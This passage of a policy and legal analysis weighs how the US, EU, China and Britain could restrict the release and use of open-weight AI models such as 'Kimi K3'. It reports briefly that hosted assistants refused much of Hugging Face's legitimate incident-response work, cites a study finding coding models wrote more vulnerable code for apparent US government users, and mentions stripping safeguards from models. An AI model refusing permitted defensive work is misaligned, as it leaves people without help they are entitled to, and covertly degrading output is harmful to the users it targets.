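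He also found the procedure unlawful. A notice from the attorney general took material out of circulation without the hearing that *Freedman* requires, and calling the notices informal did not make them lawful. DuBois compared them to the letters in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). In that case, a Rhode Island commission asked distributors to "cooperate" by withdrawing books it disliked and warned that the attorney general would deal with those who refused.

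*Pappert* is a trial court's decision, so other judges need not follow it. Blocking tools have also improved in some ways since then, but they have become worse at blocking individual pages because most websites now encrypt their traffic. An internet provider can usually see that a customer is visiting Hugging Face but not which model the customer is looking at. Unless Hugging Face cooperated, a provider told to block K3 there would have to block the whole site, including well over a million other models and the discussion around them.

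Blocking a whole site creates a First Amendment problem even if weights are not speech, because the pages lost alongside K3 would include research, documentation and argument, which certainly are. The overblocking would be smaller for a site that carried only banned weights, but its operator could move it. DuBois noted that hosts avoid this problem because they can remove one item and leave the rest. For an American host, a takedown order is therefore more precise and easier to defend than a blocking order. Blocking matters mainly for sites abroad, and it would be least precise against a general site like ModelScope.

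### What happened to the gun files

The longest American attempt to keep published files off the internet has targeted Defense Distributed's files for 3D-printed guns. In May 2013 the company posted files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol, and people reportedly downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then told the company to take them down because posting them might be an unlicensed export of weapons data. The company obeyed, but copies remained on file-sharing sites.

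Defense Distributed sued in 2015 and asked for permission to publish while the case went on. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused, two to one. The majority reasoned that a wrongful delay would end when the company won, whereas files posted in the meantime would stay online essentially forever. A developer who wanted to publish weights during a lawsuit would face the same argument. It would be stronger if the weights had never been uploaded, because the Liberator files had already been circulating for three years when the court ruled.

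The Trump administration settled in 2018 and agreed to let the files go online on 27 July. Several states sued immediately. On 31 July a federal judge in Seattle, Robert Lasnik, suspended the settlement's permission to publish, and gun-rights groups responded by posting copies on their own website. New Jersey's attorney general had also ordered the company to stop publishing the files for the state's residents. Lasnik's orders ended in 2021, after the Ninth Circuit held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing the State Department's decision. By then the files had moved to the Commerce Department's rules, which included the exception for files ready to go into a 3D printer.

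According to Krause, the company adapted by taking orders online and mailing the files to customers on USB drives and memory cards from August to November 2018. In 2020, with New Jersey's criminal law in force, it put the files back on its website with a screening system that blocks people outside the United States and people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms licence. The files were still available there when Krause wrote in February 2026.

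The litigation over New Jersey's demands has lasted more than eight years, much of it about where to hold the trial. The Fifth Circuit ruled that New Jersey's attorney general could be sued in Texas, and in March 2021 the Supreme Court declined to hear the state's appeal, according to its docket for *Grewal v. Defense Distributed* (2021). A Texas judge nonetheless transferred the claims to New Jersey. The Fifth Circuit called the transfer a mistake and asked for the claims back, but the New Jersey court refused. Krause's panel upheld that refusal and the dismissal of the speech claim. It also rejected the argument that the law was too vague because it covered files that "may be used" to program a printer. New Jersey opposed the company's latest petition to the Supreme Court on 25 November, and the justices have not yet acted on the petition, according to the docket for *Defense Distributed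 v. Davenport* (2026).

The orders restricted the company for years and still affect whom it will serve, but they did not make the files unavailable. Anyone in New Jersey could probably find a copy elsewhere in a few minutes. In all this time, no court has decided whether these particular files are speech. That delay is discouraging for any dispute over a model that its developer may replace in 100 days.

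Gun files are also small. If K3's size makes it much harder to pass around, the comparison would be too pessimistic about enforcement.

### How large K3 is, and what it takes to run

At four bits each, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes. Downloading them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over three hours.

The published files are slightly larger. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gave their size on the day of release as 1.56 terabytes. Most of the difference comes from scaling factors. NVIDIA lists K3's weights as using a four-bit format called MXFP4, in which every block of 32 weights shares an eight-bit scaling factor. This brings the total to 4.25 bits per weight, or 1.49 terabytes. The other 0.07 terabytes are probably parts of the model that Moonshot stores more precisely. The download takes about three and a half hours on a one-gigabit line,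 or a day and a half at a tenth of that speed. The whole model fits on a two-terabyte portable drive, so people could send it to each other by post, as Defense Distributed sent gun files to its customers.

Running K3 at a reasonable speed is harder, because all 1.56 terabytes should sit in the fast memory attached to AI chips, with room left for the text the model is working on. NVIDIA's B300, a top data-centre chip, has 288 gigabytes of this memory, so six could just hold the weights. Manufacturers sell these chips in servers of eight, with about 2.3 terabytes in total, and Dell's page for K3 lists one such server as compatible. It probably costs several hundred thousand dollars. The older H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone would need 20 of them.

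On these figures, compute looks much easier to police than downloads. Hundreds of thousands of people could download K3 overnight, but few of them own a machine like that, and the sellers keep records. But NVIDIA sells enormous numbers of chips for lawful work, and a sales record does not show which model the buyer runs. Renting is also cheap. If each chip costs $6 an hour, running K3 on eight of them for a weekend would cost about $2,300.

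K3's design weakens the conclusion further. According to Moonshot AI's model card, it consists largely of 896 "experts" (separate blocks of weights) and uses only 16 of them for each token. It therefore needs only 104 billion of its weights at a time, or about 55 gigabytes. A server with two terabytes of ordinary memory, which might read 500 gigabytes a second, could produce at most nine tokens a second. That is too slow for a business with many customers, but quite usable for one person willing to wait. Compressing K3 to two bits per weight would shrink it to 0.7 terabytes, with some loss of quality.

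Smaller models weaken it most. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, according to Forkast. A commenter on Hugging Face's account of its July break-in wrote that the model runs on four of NVIDIA's Spark desktop machines, which is consistent with their combined 512 gigabytes of memory. Each Spark cost about $4,000 at launch. The last row below is for a model the size of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen that another commenter asked about.

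| Model | Parameters | File size | Download at one gigabit a second | Hardware to run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.56 TB as published | 3.5 hours | A server with eight top data-centre chips |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 372 GB at four bits | 50 minutes | Four small desktop AI machines |
| A small Qwen model | 27 billion | 13.5 GB at four bits | Under 2 minutes | A good gaming computer |

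A 27-billion-parameter model is far weaker than K3, so today it matters less who runs one. But developers keep fitting more ability into fewer weights. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models able to run on a single consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. If that still holds, restricting large servers would delay private use of K3-level abilities by perhaps a year. It would limit large campaigns of attacks for longer, because running thousands of copies at once takes many chips whatever the model's size.

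### Clouds and inference providers

Most businesses that use K3 pay an inference provider for each use rather than downloading the model. These providers are nearly as easy to regulate as hosts. A rule could forbid them to offer K3, and an inspector could check their price lists to see whether they comply.

Inference providers also have less protection than hosts. Section 230 protects a company for information that somebody else provides, but not for anything the company helped to create. When an inference provider answers a question with K3, its own machines generate the text. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said they did not mean it to cover generative AI. Hugging Face could be protected when it stores K3 for download but exposed when it runs K3 for a customer.

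Cloud companies that rent out bare machines are harder to bring into a ban. They generally do not look at what customers run, and customers pay partly for that privacy. A law that punished a cloud company only for *knowingly* running K3 would miss most of this use, while one that punished it regardless of what it knew would force it to search its customers' files. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed something in between, which would require cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report when one trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Such reporting might catch a customer who rented thousands of chips, but one who rented eight for a weekend would not stand out.

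An American could also buy access to K3 from a provider in Singapore. Blocking the provider's website would raise the difficulties in *Pappert*, but Congress could instead target the payments the provider collects from American customers. It did this to foreign gambling sites in 2006, when it outlawed accepting payments for unlawful online bets. PartyGaming, then the largest online poker company, stopped serving Americans as soon as the president signed the law, but smaller sites continued to serve them.

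### Whether a ban on business use would work

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Open Source For You, thinks it is "ultimately impossible to ban China's open-source AI models" because anyone can get the weights free online. He also expects First Amendment objections. Wharton professor Ethan Mollick thinks a ban could succeed without stopping downloads if the government barred companies from hosting or using models it had not approved.

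Mollick's ban does not need to get rid of K3, which Chan rightly says nobody can now do. A company with lawyers, auditors and customers will seldom build its product on software it may not lawfully use, even if an engineer could download it in an afternoon. Section 889 of a 2018 US defence law similarly bars federal agencies from contracting with companies that use equipment from the Chinese telecoms firms Huawei or ZTE as a substantial part of their systems, even for work unrelated to the contract. Congress could extend that condition to Chinese weights and affect thousands of private firms without banning anything outright.

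Banning all businesses from using K3 would require more authority. The Commerce Department's power over foreign information technology covers use, but the Berman Amendment limits that power. A new act of Congress would avoid this limit. It would also be more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge than a ban on publishing, since a firm that uses K3 to sort invoices is not expressing anything. A newspaper or film studio that uses K3 would have a stronger First Amendment claim.

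Mollick's ban would reduce Moonshot's business in America and keep any hidden flaws in Chinese models out of American products. The evidence for such flaws is thin so far. Open Source For You cites a study by the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton that found Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when the user appeared to work for the US government. The study had no proof that anyone had intended this. The ban would do very little against ransomware gangs or would-be bioterrorists, as Amodei argued in July.

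The rule would also be awkward to apply. JP Schnapper-Casteras, a lawyer writing for the Atlantic Council in July 2026, asks how a ban would treat an American company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers, a Chinese model that an American start-up has improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe. The start-up's customers might not know which model their supplier began with. The government would have to say how much retraining makes a model American, and make suppliers disclose what they built on. Schnapper-Casteras would rather see the government prosecute fraud and trade-secret theft, restrict chips, and be selective in its own purchasing. These measures are all easier to defend in court, but none would do much about a dangerous model that is already public.

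### What lawful users would lose

Chinese models account for 45 to 46% of the business traffic that passes through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, according to Open Source For You. OpenRouter's customers tend to shop around, so the share among all American companies is probably lower. According to the same article, Chinese models cost around $0.18 per million tokens, and comparable American ones cost about $4. A company that uses ten billion tokens a month would therefore pay about $1,800 for the Chinese models or $40,000 for the American ones. Schnapper-Casteras cites a letter from the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 other signatories, who reported that nearly half of the founders in a survey used open-weight models in their products. Some of these founders could switch to American open models, which Amazon's Ergo has made easier since December, so they would lose less from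 a ban on Chinese weights than from a ban on all open ones.

In July, an intruder got into Hugging Face through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Staff then had to give a model real attack commands. They turned to GLM-5.2 because Claude Opus and Fable refused much of this work, not because of price, according to a later company post quoted in Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership*.

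Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions a second advantage. Because Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, it did not have to send the attacker's data or the stolen credentials to an outside firm. The disclosure advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. It also states that the incident is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

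A strict ban on using Chinese models would have made this investigation illegal, or at least slower. Congress could exempt security work, but an exemption that required an application would come too late for a company with an intruder already in its systems. A general exemption for defending one's own network, with no application required, would be better. But many companies would then lawfully hold the weights, which would make a ban on possession even harder to enforce.

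### People who keep a copy

A ban on hosting model weights would be easier to enforce than a ban on possessing them. A host offers the weights to the public, so anyone can prove the offence by visiting the page. The police need a warrant to look for a private copy on somebody's drive, and a judge will grant one only if they have some reason to suspect that person.

If weights are speech, the Constitution also protects possession more than distribution. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state could not punish a man for keeping obscene films at home, even though it could punish the person who sold them. The Court rejected Georgia's argument that it needed the possession law to enforce its ban on distribution. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), however, the Court allowed states to punish possession of child pornography, because each copy continues the harm to the child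 and because a possession law encourages people to destroy what they have.

Model weights do not fit either case neatly. Keeping K3 on a drive harms nobody, unlike keeping an image of abuse. But *Stanley* left governments free to ban possession of objects such as guns and drugs, and said in a footnote that there might be compelling reasons to forbid possession of material that could be used to injure the United States. The government would rely on that footnote for a model that had shown bioweapons ability in a serious test, but its argument would be weak for K3 in general.

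At least one bill in Congress came close to punishing downloads. In January 2025 Senator Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of AI technology developed in China, with up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations. On a natural reading, downloading DeepSeek's weights would have been an import. The bill, which did not pass, would have covered only new downloads. To cover existing copies, a law would have to give their owners time to delete them, since Congress cannot punish people for a download that was lawful when they made it.

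Somebody who downloads K3 by BitTorrent normally uploads pieces of it to strangers at the same time, and so may commit both offences at once. In *United States v. Shaffer* (2007), the Tenth Circuit upheld a man's conviction for distributing child pornography because he had left the files in a shared folder where others could take them. A law that punished only distribution might therefore cover a student who downloaded K3 this way out of curiosity, but not one who copied it from a friend's drive. Congress could avoid this by requiring proof that the person meant to supply the weights to others.

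## Models published in Europe and China

An American ban on publishing weights would not stop Moonshot from uploading its next model from Beijing. International law lets a country write rules about conduct abroad that harms people at home, but its police and courts cannot act in another country without that country's permission. The Permanent Court of International Justice set out this distinction in the *Lotus* case in 1927. An American court might fine Moonshot in its absence, but Chinese courts would not collect the money, since courts generally refuse to enforce other countries' penalties.

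A government can therefore pressure a foreign publisher only through things within its reach, such as the publisher's customers, bank accounts, travelling staff and local hosts.

### What a foreign publisher has to lose

Brazil used several of these measures against the social network X in 2024. X had closed its Brazilian office after a Supreme Court judge threatened to arrest its representative for disobeying takedown orders. The judge then ordered internet providers to block X and froze the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, another of Elon Musk's companies. X appointed a new representative, paid about $5 million in fines and was back online in October.

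Italy had less success with the model developer DeepSeek. In January 2025 the Italian data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. The company had told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but Italians could still download the weights of its R1 model from Hugging Face.

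A foreign developer's staff can be arrested when they travel. Canada detained Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, for nearly three years after the United States charged her with misleading a bank. The threat of arrest deters people who might visit a country that would extradite them, but it requires a criminal charge, and an ordinary licensing law may not create a criminal offence.

Moonshot has foreign income to protect. Sharma notes that its revenue from selling access to its models had reportedly tripled since it released K3. A government might persuade Moonshot to hold back a model by threatening this income, but the threat would need to come from a large market. Such a threat would not affect an anonymous group or a university laboratory with nothing to sell.

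### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to meet safety duties as a condition of access to the EU market. It applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on that market, including by offering it for download, wherever the company is based and whether or not it charges for the model.

Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to keep technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that publishes its weights and architecture under a free and open-source licence needs only the copyright policy and the summary. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines interpret this exemption narrowly, excluding licences that impose extra terms on users above a certain size. Kimi K3 probably doesn't qualify because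 its licence has such terms for large hosting businesses, but GLM-5.2 could.

Even a fully open model loses the exemption if it poses "systemic risk", meaning that its abilities are advanced enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The AI Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. K3 uses 104 billion weights for each token. At six operations per weight, its training would have passed the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot reported using 15.5 trillion to train K2, a much smaller model from 2025, so K3 is very likely above the threshold. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

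The developer of a systemic-risk model must test it, including by attacking it, and must reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. All developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold. This deadline may fall well before training ends. According to the act's preamble, the notice is especially important for open releases because compliance may be harder after release. But the developer does not need the Commission's approval to upload the weights.

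### The power to restrict, withdraw or recall

Article 93 lets the Commission "request" that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission's AI Office would normally first ask the developer for documents. If these are inadequate, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself after consulting a board of national representatives. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an evaluation by issuing an alert. The office may then open a "structured dialogue", in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission makes binding. Before imposing a measure, the Commission must usually give the developer at least ten working days to respond. The developer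 can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

Article 93 requires a "serious and substantiated concern" before the Commission can ask for measures to reduce a risk, but it does not repeat this condition for a recall. A court would probably expect at least as much evidence for the harsher step, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, six days after Moonshot published K3's weights. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, was mainly about postponing the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, and did not change this date. The Commission does not appear to have used Article 93 against any model so far. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the original DeepSeek R1 is not yet a likely target.

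#### Recalling a file

The AI Act defines "recall" only for AI systems, which are finished products such as chatbots or hiring tools. Recall means getting the system back, taking it out of service or disabling it. None of these is possible for a downloaded copy of K3.

In practice, a recall of K3 would mean Moonshot deleting its official K3 pages, no longer offering the model to Europeans and perhaps asking them to erase their copies. A German company would not have to delete its copy, because Article 93 is addressed to developers. National regulators have a separate power over AI systems that present a risk, and could use it against a product the company had built on K3. This could remove K3 from commercial products one at a time, but would not affect private copies.

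Withdrawal is more useful, because it stops further supply. It would be most effective in the first hours after an upload, but even a hurried Commission procedure takes longer than that. For open weights, the Commission's best opportunity is therefore between the developer's notification and the release, though it is unclear whether Article 93 lets it forbid the release of a model that has never been on the market. A developer might also avoid the question by excluding Europe, as Meta did in 2024 when it did not license the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 to people and companies based in the EU. Europeans could still get the files from someone else's copy.

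### When someone who modifies a model becomes its provider

The AI Act calls the responsible developer a "provider". Under the 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third as much compute as the original training.

Suppose a model took 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train, so the limit for modifiers is 4 × 10^24. A company that trains it further with 5 × 10^24 operations becomes a provider, and because the total is now 1.7 × 10^25, it also takes on the systemic-risk duties. If one company instead adds 3 × 10^24 operations and a second company then adds another 3 × 10^24, neither becomes a provider, although together they have added half as much training as the original received.

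The limit is high. One of NVIDIA's H100 chips might perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so 4 × 10^24 operations would take 1,000 of them about 116 days. At $2 per chip per hour, that would cost about $5.6 million. If the original model's compute is unknown, the guidelines set the limit for a systemic-risk model at a third of 10^25 operations, which is only slightly lower.

This rule protects the small companies and students whom American developers worry about under the SAFE AI Act. But someone who strips K3's safeguards with a small edit and uploads the result also has no duties as a provider. Moonshot remains responsible for the original K3, which leaves no one responsible under these rules for the modified version, the one most useful to a criminal. The guidelines could have added a test based on what the modified model can do, though modifiers would have found it harder to apply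 to themselves.

### Hosts under the Digital Services Act

A stripped copy would still need a host. The EU's Digital Services Act requires every hosting service that serves Europeans, including Hugging Face, to let people report illegal content. A report must explain why the content is illegal and give its exact location. The host must assess the report carefully and without undue delay, and must give the uploader reasons if it removes the file. A host is not liable for content it does not know is illegal, but a clear report can give it that knowledge. It must then act quickly to stay protected. National authorities can also order hosts to act against illegal content.

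A notice works only if some other law makes the file illegal. Telling Hugging Face that K3 is good at hacking would not be enough, because EU law does not forbid possessing or sharing a model for that reason. Once the Commission had ordered K3's withdrawal, a notice about Moonshot's own page would be much stronger. A notice about a copy altered by someone else would be weaker, because that person may not be a provider.

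EU law also bars governments from making hosts monitor everything they store. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook* (2019), a case about insults to an Austrian politician, the EU's Court of Justice let national courts order a host to remove posts identical to one already ruled illegal. The orders can also cover equivalent posts, if the host can find them without making its own legal assessment. Such orders would work better against exact copies of model weights than against derivatives.

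### Beijing's export catalogue

Only the Chinese government could directly stop Moonshot, DeepSeek or Z.ai from publishing their models. In July 2026, eight days before K3 was announced, Reuters reported that the Ministry of Commerce had been meeting technology companies to discuss limits on overseas access to China's best models. According to the Reuters story as carried by The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), the talks covered both open and closed models, and the limits might apply only to future ones. Officials also discussed making the leak or theft of AI technology an offence under the national security law.

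A group of Chinese legal experts had already proposed a tiered system in May. Developers of basic open-source tools would file a simple notice, and more advanced technology would go through a security review. The most sensitive models would stay unpublished or be restricted to use within China. Restricting an open model to one country is hardly practical, because anyone who downloads the weights can send them abroad.

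#### The law behind the limits

China could use its existing Foreign Trade Law, which lets the government list technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In 2020 the government added recommendation algorithms to the list, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok. The July 2025 version, the *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), added battery manufacturing. A separate 2020 law on exports of dual-use items (those with civilian and military uses) could also cover AI models.

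TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reported in July that the new limits might go into the catalogue's next revision, and that companies had warned regulators about tighter controls. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft revision that would add 23 AI technologies.

The draft would ban companies from exporting technology that uses AI to generate malicious code, and would require a licence to export technology that uses AI to find software flaws. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, describes further details from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. The draft would ban the export of models trained on what China classes as "core data" and restrict the export of those trained on "important data". It would also restrict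 the export of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, models with more than 2 trillion parameters, and models that rank in the global top ten for capability.

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it is over the size limit. But to pass 10^26 operations, it would have needed about 160 trillion tokens of training, ten times what the EU's threshold requires and probably far more than Moonshot used. The ranking is hard for a developer to apply because a rival's release can push a model out of the top ten at any time.

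#### Restricted, but almost automatically licensed

A listing would not by itself stop open releases. In *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a set of answers to reporters, China's Ministry of Commerce promised automatic licences for open-sourcing AI technology, so companies could in effect export as soon as they filed. Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt, so the draft does not cover copies of K3 already in circulation. It also does not cover paid access over the internet, apps, or small models that run on a user's device.

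Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October. The notice that introduced this duty, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), requires companies to state the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value of each export. These requirements suit a private licence better than an open release, which has no particular recipient and no price. But Yuyuan Tantian said that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and obtained the right to release models openly and license them abroad.

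Chinese developers have continued to release model weights. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported on Z.ai's latest model six days after the draft appeared, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. Public comments closed on 15 November, and the revised catalogue still seems to be pending. An opinion article in the same Singapore newspaper, *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), describes Beijing as allowing the releases while making clear that it can stop them.

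Registration gives the ministry advance notice of a release, which the US Commerce Department does not have. Officials could also later refuse the licences they now promise to grant automatically, and they would not need a new statute to do so.

#### Why Beijing has allowed releases so far

Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing could have stopped DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and K3 by legal or other means, so officials evidently did not consider them an unacceptable risk. Open releases bring Chinese companies attention, investment and talent, and suit those that lack the chips to serve every customer themselves. A Z.ai product director similarly said, in an interview that Uren quotes, that openness was necessary "right now for people to use our models".

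Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would end this policy, since the state already watches the platforms where they would have to organise. He thinks a cyberattack on Chinese interests would be more likely to end it. Uren goes further and expects Beijing to lose patience as models become more dangerous. The October draft supports their view that hacking is the main concern, because it singles out malicious code, but the promise of automatic licences suggests that officials still value openness more.

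### A Chinese limit compared with an American ban

If the Chinese government began refusing licences, Moonshot would have to withhold K4's weights. Its founders, staff and offices are in China, and a Chinese court is unlikely to overrule the government on national security. The refusal would affect users everywhere, whereas an American ban on hosting would leave K4 available on ModelScope and in Europe.

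A Chinese limit would therefore slow the spread of dangerous open models more than an American ban would, at least while the leading ones are Chinese. Sharma argues that countries that adopt Chinese models come to depend more on the next release than on the weights they already have. They could keep using K3, but it would gradually fall behind. American companies that use Chinese models would also lose access to their successors, even if Congress did nothing.

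The side effects would be awkward for Washington. The draft doesn't restrict paid online access, so foreign customers could still use the newest Chinese model, but they would have to send their data to its developer, which is the arrangement that worries American officials most. A company that now runs K3 on its own machines would have to accept that or use an older model. Beijing could also decide which foreign partners received the weights, and the ministry has already promised easier exports to members of its World AI Cooperation Organization.

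The two governments might also block different models. American safety bills address what a model could help an attacker do, while the Chinese draft also protects data and commercial advantage, so it could block a harmless model trained on "core data".

### A British ban defined by purpose

The United Kingdom has banned models made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images. The Crime and Policing Act, which received royal assent in April 2026, makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply such a tool, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Ministers bring many of the act's provisions into force by regulation, so an offence does not necessarily apply from the day of assent. The government also added a scheme that lets authorised testers check whether ordinary models can produce such images, testing that would otherwise risk breaking the law.

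The offence applies regardless of a model's size or capability score. It would cover a small file that fine-tunes an image model for this purpose, even if the file took an hour to make on a home computer. The underlying image model would usually remain lawful because its developer did not make it for that purpose. This solves the problem of derivatives. The purpose is often obvious from the training images or the seller's advertising, and almost nobody has a lawful reason to own such a tool.

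A ban on hacking models would be harder to define this way. Defenders and attackers use the same abilities, and Moonshot can truthfully say that it built K3 for general work. The approach could work for a derivative fine-tuned on ransomware and sold to criminals. Britain's Computer Misuse Act already makes it an offence to supply a tool intending it to be used for hacking. Neither law would have stopped Moonshot from publishing K3, but a ban defined by purpose would be one of the easier ones to justify in most countries.

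### What an agreement on release would have to settle

Any international agreement would need to include China and the United States. In September 2026 the two countries set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents involving advanced AI, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). China's commerce ministry has also called for cooperation on the risks of AI technology spreading and escaping control. Neither government has publicly proposed a treaty on open weights, but other proposals cover parts of what such a treaty would need.

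The parties would have to agree on which models to hold back. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing, including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, proposed red lines under which no AI system should greatly help people design weapons of mass destruction or be able to carry out a seriously damaging cyberattack on its own. These aims are sensible but do not settle a borderline case like K3, so negotiators would still need a test and a pass mark. They might find it easier to agree on which models to test, since China's draft and the FRONTIER bill in Congress both set the threshold at 10^26 operations.

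Somebody would then have to run the tests. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set their own risk thresholds and not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. The signatories included Amazon, Meta and Zhipu (now Z.ai), so several important publishers of open weights have already accepted that some models should not be deployed. But each company judges its own models. Britain and the United States tested K3 together. A similar arrangement with China would require each side to show the other how it measures hacking ability, which would come close to revealing its own hacking methods.

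Compliance with a rule limited to release would be easier to check than compliance with most arms control agreements, because anyone can see a published model. Enforcement would require little more than people watching the main hosts, although an anonymous upload could lead to a dispute over whether a company had deliberately leaked its own model. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that favours halting the development of superintelligence, proposed an agreement that would cap training itself at 10^24 operations. Enforcing that cap would require tracking chips and inspecting data centres.

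The agreement would also need a rule in case one side's closed models got far ahead of the models either side allowed to be released openly. China might reasonably object that a freeze on open weights protected Anthropic's and OpenAI's sales while American chip controls held back Chinese companies. It would probably ask for something in return, such as easier access to chips. Both sides might accept scheduled releases after independent tests, which the Manhattan Institute proposed for American laboratories, more readily than a permanent ceiling.

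Other countries could undermine the bargain. The French company Mistral publishes the weights of capable models, as do developers in South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate export controls, is a poor basis for a wider agreement because China is not a member and its software controls exempt anything in the public domain. Members would have to narrow that exemption, and they would then face the same free-expression and enforcement problems at home as the United States.
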